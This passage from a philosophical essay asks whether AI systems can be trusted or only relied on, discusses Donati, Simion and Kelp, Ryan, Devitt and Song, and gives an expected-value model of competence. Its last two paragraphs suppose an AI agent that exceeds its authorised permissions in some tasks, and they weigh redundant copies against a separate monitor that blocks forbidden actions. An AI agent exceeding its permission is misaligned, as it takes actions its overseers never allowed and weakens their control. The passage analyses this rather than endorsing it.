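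Song, Savulescu and Dunn (2026), in *Beyond the algorithm*, rethink the network account through a utility analysis with several dimensions and lexical thresholds. In general, a lexical threshold is a minimum that takes priority over other considerations. For example, a hospital might refuse to let faster diagnosis compensate for an unacceptable rate of missed tumours.

### Moral decisions and distrust

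Donati thinks both sides of this dispute leave out a moral element. Those who speak only of reliance put a driverless car in the same category as a shelf. Simion and Kelp call the car trustworthy, but their definition is so broad that it also covers things with no moral significance. Donati places sophisticated machines between people and ordinary objects. These machines are not moral agents, but a driverless car may have to decide which of two pedestrians to put at risk, and its passengers trust it to decide in a way that fits society's values.

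High stakes alone do not explain the difference, because a dam can kill thousands of people and nobody thinks it makes decisions. Donati answers a similar objection about landmines by saying that an autonomous weapon, unlike a mine, assesses the situation and decides whether to attack, and that its behaviour is uncertain. This difference from a mine is real and explains why people need to know how the weapon makes its choices, but it does not show that the weapon is itself answerable for them.

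Her criticism of Simion and Kelp is partly right. They do say that AI systems should be safe and just, but only to the extent that safety and justice are part of the systems' proper functioning. If a dictator's surveillance system has the function of finding peaceful critics, it could be highly trustworthy at that task.

Restricting the word "trust" to agents also has a disadvantage. *Making Trust Safe for AI? (2023)* argues that philosophers have overlooked how agent-centred accounts of trust limit our ability to *distrust* things that are not agents. Suppose a free torch app secretly sends its users' locations to advertisers. The light and the tracking both work every time, so "unreliable" is the wrong word for the app, but people should certainly not trust it. Someone who thinks we can only rely on software, not trust it, could reply that the company deserves the distrust. That is usually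 true, but users often do not know who made a program, and they still need a way to warn each other about it.

### What adaptability and redundancy add

Adaptability and redundancy can improve a system on any of these views, but they mostly affect how well it achieves an aim, not which aim it has.

| Position | What adaptability and redundancy can improve | What they leave open |
|---|---|---|
| Ryan | The grounds for relying on the machine | Motives and responsibility |
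| Devitt | The machine's competence | The makers' integrity |
| Simion and Kelp | The disposition to meet function-based obligations | Which functions the system has, and whom they benefit |
| Song | The reliability of the machines in a network | The goodwill of the people in it |
| Donati | Technical performance | Whether the machine's decisions fit moral values |

Greater competence can even make a system worse to rely on. Suppose that a system has an aim that suits the trustor with probability *i*, and that it achieves its aim, whatever that is, with probability *c*. If success is worth *G* to the trustor when the aim suits her, costs her *L* when it does not, and failure makes no difference, the expected value of relying on the system is

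*c*[*iG* − (1 − *i*)*L*].

Raising *c* helps only if the part in brackets is positive. If *G* is £100 and *L* is £900, *i* has to be above 0.9. Doubling *c* from 0.45 to 0.9 doubles an expected gain of £22.50 when *i* is 0.95, but doubles an expected loss of £45 when *i* is 0.8. Likewise, a recommender that adapts to each viewer's moods may be better at keeping people watching but worse for them, and a backup server would only keep it running.

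An agent's respect for its limits can also matter separately from its skill. Suppose a company tests a highly capable AI agent, finds that it does not reliably stay within its authorised scope, and decides not to release it. Ryan could agree with Simion and Kelp about this agent despite their dispute, because it is neither reliable nor trustworthy in keeping to its limits. On Devitt's model, the decision to hold it back is evidence about the company's integrity rather than the agent's. The evidence is modest, because the company may also have legal and commercial reasons for the decision.

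More adaptability would not necessarily correct this kind of fault, because a more resourceful agent may find more ways to exceed its permission. Extra copies might not help either. Suppose an agent exceeds its permission in 2% of tasks because it misunderstands what it may do. If three copies shared that misunderstanding and voted on each action, the rate would still be 2%. A separate monitor that blocked 90% of the forbidden actions would reduce the rate to 0.2%. But somebody has to tell the monitor which actions to forbid, so this kind of redundancy can only enforce limits that people have already chosen.
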